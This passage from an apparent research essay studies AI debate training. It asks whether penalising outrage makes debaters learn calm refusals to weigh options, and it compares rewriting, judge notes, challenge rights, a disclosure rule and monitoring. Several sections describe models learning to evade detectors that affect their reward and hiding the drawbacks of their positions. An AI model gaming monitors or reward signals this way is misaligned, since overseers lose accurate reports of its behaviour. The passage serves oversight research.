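A penalty on outrage would not apply to most calm refusals to compare, so a developer might try changing what the judge reads, what the judge knows, or the rules of the debate. The table shows how five such designs would treat Speech B, the outraged speech from the city's debate, and Speech C, the calm refusal to compare.

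| Design | Speech B | Speech C | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral rewriting:** a separate model puts every speech into plain words before the judge reads it | Loses its anger but keeps its refusal | Hardly changes | Altered facts and weakened accusations |
| **Note to the judge:** the judge sees the detector's finding, and the reward formula has no penalty | Comes with a warning | Comes with a warning only if the detector looks for refusals | Judges may distrust honest speeches |
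| **Right to challenge:** the opponent can question a refusal to compare, and the debater must answer | Has to defend its refusal | Has to defend its refusal | Longer debates |
| **Disclosure rule:** a debater who says an option may not be weighed must state what the city loses without it | Must mention flood deaths | Must mention flood deaths | A detector that recognizes refusals |
| **Monitoring:** the developer tracks the detector's scores but keeps them out of the reward | No direct effect | No direct effect | People's time to read samples |

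### Rewriting speeches in plain words

With neutral rewriting, a debater gains nothing from angry words because they never reach the judge, so the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight. But a faithful rewrite of Speech B might read as follows:

> The city should not weigh the survival of newborns against money. Voters should remove officials who choose the flood wall.

This is close to Speech C. The rewriter would have made the very substitution that debaters might otherwise learn in training.

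Feroz and Kunst (2026) ran a related test in *Can AI Debias the News?*, using headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They first had OpenAI's o3-mini replace charged words, so that Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism." The 176 Republicans in the experiment found the altered headlines no more trustworthy than the originals and were no more open to the headlines' viewpoint. The substitutes had to remain somewhat emotive, so blander words might have worked better.

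In a second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences, and it changed "is a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination." Trust in the headlines rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale among conservatives and by 0.16 among liberals. But this kind of rewrite turns a claim into a report of someone's opinion. In the city's debate, it could turn "The hospital counted the same newborns twice" into "The hospital's count is viewed as too high," which gives the judge less to check.

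Feroz and Kunst asked other conservatives whether each rewrite had added, removed or changed a factual claim. These raters said it had in 24.0% of judgments for the word swaps and 38.1% for the rephrased headlines. The rewrites that affected readers also seemed to alter the facts more often. Average ratings can hide such changes. The rephrased headlines still averaged 5.31 out of 7 for having the same meaning, and Chen and Eger's rewritten arguments averaged 4.5 out of 5 for similar content.

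AI judges may also exaggerate the benefits of rewriting. When six OpenAI models played the Republican readers, all six rated the headlines with swapped words as more trustworthy, although the real readers had not. A developer who tested a rewriter only on AI judges might adopt one that doesn't benefit human readers.

Rewriting could still make judges fairer to people who write differently. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI models decide remedies for consumer complaints, each written in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status. GPT-4o-mini awarded money slightly more often to complaints in college-educated and higher-status styles, with each gap less than one percentage point. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style reduced these two gaps by 94% and 87%, and the model remained about as sensitive to the facts.

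The same rewriting reversed two gaps in another model, Jev, which began to favor the styles of younger and less educated writers. The rewriting also didn't make either model's decisions on individual complaints detectably more consistent. Two AI auditors checked a sample of the rewrites for factual changes that could affect the remedy. At least one auditor flagged 6.5% of the texts, but only 0.2% were flagged by both, so the true error rate is unclear.

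Removing formatting is a safer kind of rewriting because it doesn't change the words. In tests for *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the formatted version of an answer 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The paper recommends making the formatting uniform before AI models judge the answers, or telling the models to ignore it.

### Correcting the votes instead of the speeches

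A developer could also leave the speeches unchanged and remove the estimated effect of style from the results. Public leaderboards already do this. On Arena.ai, people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the site's default ranking has adjusted for style since May 2025. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as finding out what people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

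Applied to debate, the method would fit this formula to many votes:

P(A wins) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ(s_A − s_B))

Here r is the strength of each debater's case, s is the detector's score for that debater's speech, and γ is the estimated effect of that score on votes. The function σ converts the total into a probability. To remove the effect of style, the developer sets γ to zero and recalculates the probability.

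Suppose an outraged speech scores 0.70 and wins 58% of the votes against a calm speech that scores 0.10. If outrage accounts for the whole advantage, γ is about 0.54, and the adjusted share is 50%. A calm refusal that scores 0.15 and wins 56% against the same speech would still have an adjusted share of about 55%. So the correction has the same weakness as the penalty, because it can remove only what the detector scores.

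Adjusting scores for style can also remove credit for merit. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, adjusted a French leaderboard for formatting, length and language, using about 127,000 votes. The adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks, but the new ranking did not match independent tests of capability any better. Its correlation with a broad capability index was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw ranking. This may be because better models write better-organized answers. Adjusting for outrage could cause the same problem if debaters expressed outrage more often when they had discovered real wrongdoing.

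Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. A developer could similarly compare raw and adjusted verdicts, then read the debates in which they differ.

### Telling the judge what the detector found

In this design, the judge sees the detector's finding as a note beside the speech. A judge who reads "This speech condemns people who disagree" can decide whether the condemnation is fair. If the detector wrongly flags the accusation that the hospital counted newborns twice, the judge can ignore the note, whereas a penalty would automatically reduce the debater's reward.

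Debaters would still benefit from evading the detector, because a note that loses them votes also lowers their reward. A detector that looks only for outrage would also give Speech C a low score, which a judge might take as a sign of fairness. A prompted language model could write a more useful note, such as "The speaker tells you not to compare the two projects."

It is unclear whether such notes would work on people. In the detective debates, only 30% of participants identified the side that had used a manipulative tactic, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether a warning before the verdict would help.

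Labels that say only that a message is AI-generated have had little effect on its persuasiveness. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found this for political messages. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), talking with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. The paper also reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion, but this may add little in a debate, where the judge already knows that both sides want to win.

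More explicit warnings can change what people think of an AI system without changing its influence much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Warnings about the flattery changed their view of the chatbot but had limited effect on how far they accepted its advice. A note about a specific sentence might work better because the judge could check it, but none of these experiments tested that.

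Warnings seem more effective with AI judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added fake citations to wrong answers but not to right ones. Warning the judges about bias toward cited answers raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma 4, a smaller model.

They also showed the judges a critique from a separately trained bias detector, which is closer to the design here. They tested three judges on three biases that the detector had not learned to recognize. The critique lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations, by at most 2.6 points.

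In all three of these new tests, the suspicious style always accompanied the wrong answer, and Yin and colleagues did not test what happens when it accompanies the right one. A judge could therefore do well by automatically distrusting that style, but this habit would hurt an honest debater who called real fraud disgraceful.

A checklist for judges wouldn't need a detector. Among the people who explained their verdicts in the detective debates, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Focusing on evidence may not have caused the difference, since careful readers may both notice evidence and judge well. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide, but they haven't tested this. For the city's debate, a developer could add the question "What would the city lose under each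 option?" A judge would then have to look for the deaths that Speech C leaves out.

### Letting the opponent demand an answer

The opponent in the city's debate can already reply to a refusal, but the debater can ignore the reply. A right to challenge would let the opponent ask, "What happens to people by the river if the city doesn't build the wall?" The debater would have to answer before the debate continued, and the judge would read the question and the answer. This rule would treat Speeches B and C alike and wouldn't need a detector.

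American policy debate, a competitive school format, has a similar procedure. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post by a former debater, recommends it as a model. After each of the four opening speeches, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. The later speeches may not introduce new arguments. AI debate would need a similar restriction, because otherwise a debater could save its refusal for the last speech, when nobody can challenge it.

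An opponent might also abuse the right by questioning everything. One reply to the post describes a possible solution that Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020, which is to let a debater give up some reward to get another round. Suppose each challenge reduces the challenger's reward by 0.02. If a challenge cuts the refusing side's votes from 56% to 51%, the challenger gains 0.05 in votes, for a net gain of 0.03. A pointless challenge that gains only one vote in 100 would leave the challenger 0.01 worse off.

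The main danger is that a debater will evade the question. It could reply that the city has a duty to newborns and that the question misses the point, and the judge would have to notice that this doesn't answer it. The same commenter suggests prompting or training the judge to enforce a similar rule, which would bar debaters from saving new arguments for the last speech. Another commenter warns that extra roles and rules could make AI debate harder to analyze and weaken the benefits of having a model argue against itself. Both commenters think human debate is more useful for learning how debates go wrong than for learning how to fix them.

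The post and its replies contain proposals but no experiments. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a right to challenge refusals in AI debate.

### Requiring a debater to state the cost

Under the disclosure rule, a debater who says or implies that the judge must not weigh an option must also state what would be lost without that option. The rule applies whether the speech is angry or calm. A checker, which could be a language model, looks for both parts, and the debater loses reward only if the first is present and the second is missing.

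Speech C would pass if the debater added one sentence:

> Without the flood wall, about 25 people would probably die over the next twenty years, and I still say the newborns come first.

The judge can now compare the two projects, even though the debater argues against comparing them. Speech B would pass with the same addition despite its insults, so a developer who also wanted to discourage insults would need another measure.

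In the debate about starving a besieged city, the rule would let a debater state the law correctly without losing reward, as long as it also told the judge the harm of obeying that law. The debater could still speak with moral force, for example by saying, "No army may do this, even if the siege lasts five months longer and 9,000 of our soldiers die."

Mistakes would probably do less damage too. If the checker wrongly flags a refusal, the debater can add a sentence about the other option instead of weakening or dropping a true accusation. This takes up space under a word limit but leaves the argument intact.

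The rule depends on the checker recognizing implicit refusals, such as calling the unit "a baseline commitment" and the wall "a discretionary item." Language models often miss implicit demands, and debaters in training would have reason to exploit this. Debaters might also meet the requirement with a vague phrase such as "some flood risk remains." The checker could require a figure whenever the debate has provided one, and the opponent could correct a figure that was too low.

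Debaters would also need clear instructions. In their experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed debaters that they were "not allowed to concede." A debater might take that as a reason to hide the drawbacks of its position, so the developer should explain that stating a drawback doesn't count as conceding. It is unclear whether anyone has tried a rule like this in debate training.

### Measuring without penalizing

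If a developer monitors outrage without penalizing it, debaters have no direct reason to evade the detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda found that models can learn to avoid a monitor when it affects their reward. A mediocre detector may also be good enough to track average levels of outrage.

Suppose a detector flags 75% of outraged speeches and 25% of the others. If p is the true share of outraged speeches, the share it flags is

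0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

If the flagged share rises from 27.5% to 35% during training, the share of outraged speeches has risen from 5% to 20%. This calculation works only while the error rates stay the same, so people would have to recheck a sample as the debaters' style changed.

Monitoring can detect a change without showing whether the change is harmful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a language model to look for manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in conversations about public policy. The model found them in 30.3% of responses when the researchers explicitly steered the chatbot toward manipulation, and in 8.8% otherwise. But some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less. The study measured how chatbots behaved in conversations, so it didn't test whether a developer could use such a count to detect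 changes during training.

If outrage rises, the developer still has to respond, perhaps by changing the judge's instructions or stopping the run. Always choosing the run with the lowest outrage score would bring back some of the pressure to evade the detector. People would also have to read some of the speeches to find calm refusals.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

As a first step that needs no training, researchers could write an honest comparison, an outraged refusal and a calm refusal for each side of the same debates, keeping the facts as similar as possible, and ask people to judge. Liu and colleagues used this approach when they gave each manipulative tactic to both the right and the wrong side. If neither kind of refusal won more votes than an honest comparison, training would be unlikely to reinforce refusals, and researchers could postpone the rest of the experiment.

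Otherwise, the researchers would train copies of one model under four conditions: no penalty, a penalty based on a word list, a penalty based on a prompted language model, and the disclosure rule. Everything else would stay the same, including the judge and the word limit. Each condition would need several training runs, because a model might learn calm refusals by chance in a single run. The researchers would choose the penalty weights using a separate set of questions, spending equal effort on each condition.

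**Questions.** Half the debates would have known answers that the judge can't see, such as whether a past health program reduced deaths. The other half would be about values, like the city's choice. Among the questions with known answers, the side that is easier to moralize should be right half the time. Suppose a penalty takes 8 percentage points of the vote from that side whether or not it is right. Accuracy would rise by 8 points where that side is wrong and fall by 8 where it is right, so average accuracy would not change. If that side were always wrong, the same penalty would look like an 8-point improvement.

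**Judges.** An AI judge could supply the verdicts for training, but people should judge the final debates, because AI models reacted differently from people in several of the experiments above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, the researchers would need about 1,470 independent verdicts per condition. Verdicts on the same debate aren't fully independent, so they would need more. In debates about values, judges could give their verdict and then answer factual questions, such as how many people the flood wall would save.

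*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues) recommends recording every turn, the evidence, and the judge's verdict, reasons and expertise. The reasons would be especially useful here because they could show whether a judge had weighed both options or repeated a debater's refusal to weigh them.

To measure unthinkability framing, at least two people would read each speech without knowing the detector's score or the training condition. They would record whether the speech says or implies that the judge should not weigh an option, whether it states the cost, and whether it expresses outrage. They should count refusals phrased in budget jargon as well as obvious ones.

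To test for false penalties, the researchers would collect calm, honest speeches that quote a witness, and have speakers of different dialects and languages write equivalent versions of the testimony. They would then compare how often each version loses reward. People should write and check these versions, because AI rewriting can change the facts. In Priest's experiment, one AI auditor flagged important factual changes in 3.3% of the versions written in different styles, and the other in 11.7%.

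The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. The main results could then count for or against the penalty as follows.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Neither outrage nor refusals become common without a penalty | The penalty is unnecessary with this judge and these questions |
| Refusals fall, average accuracy rises, and false penalties are rare in every dialect and language | The penalty works |
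| Detector scores fall, but people find as many refusals as before | Debaters changed their wording, which counts against the penalty |
| Accuracy rises where the moralized side is wrong but falls as much where it is right | The penalty handicaps one side without helping judges |
| One dialect or language loses reward much more often | The detector is unfit for those debates, even if average accuracy improves |
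| The disclosure rule improves accuracy as much, with fewer false penalties | The rule should replace the penalty |

The language-model penalty would be better than the word-list penalty if it reduced calm refusals while the word-list penalty reduced only outrage, provided that it didn't also discourage legitimate moral arguments. To check this, the coders could count how often debaters call something unjust or cruel and give reasons. A large drop in such arguments would count against the penalty even if judges became more accurate on the factual questions.
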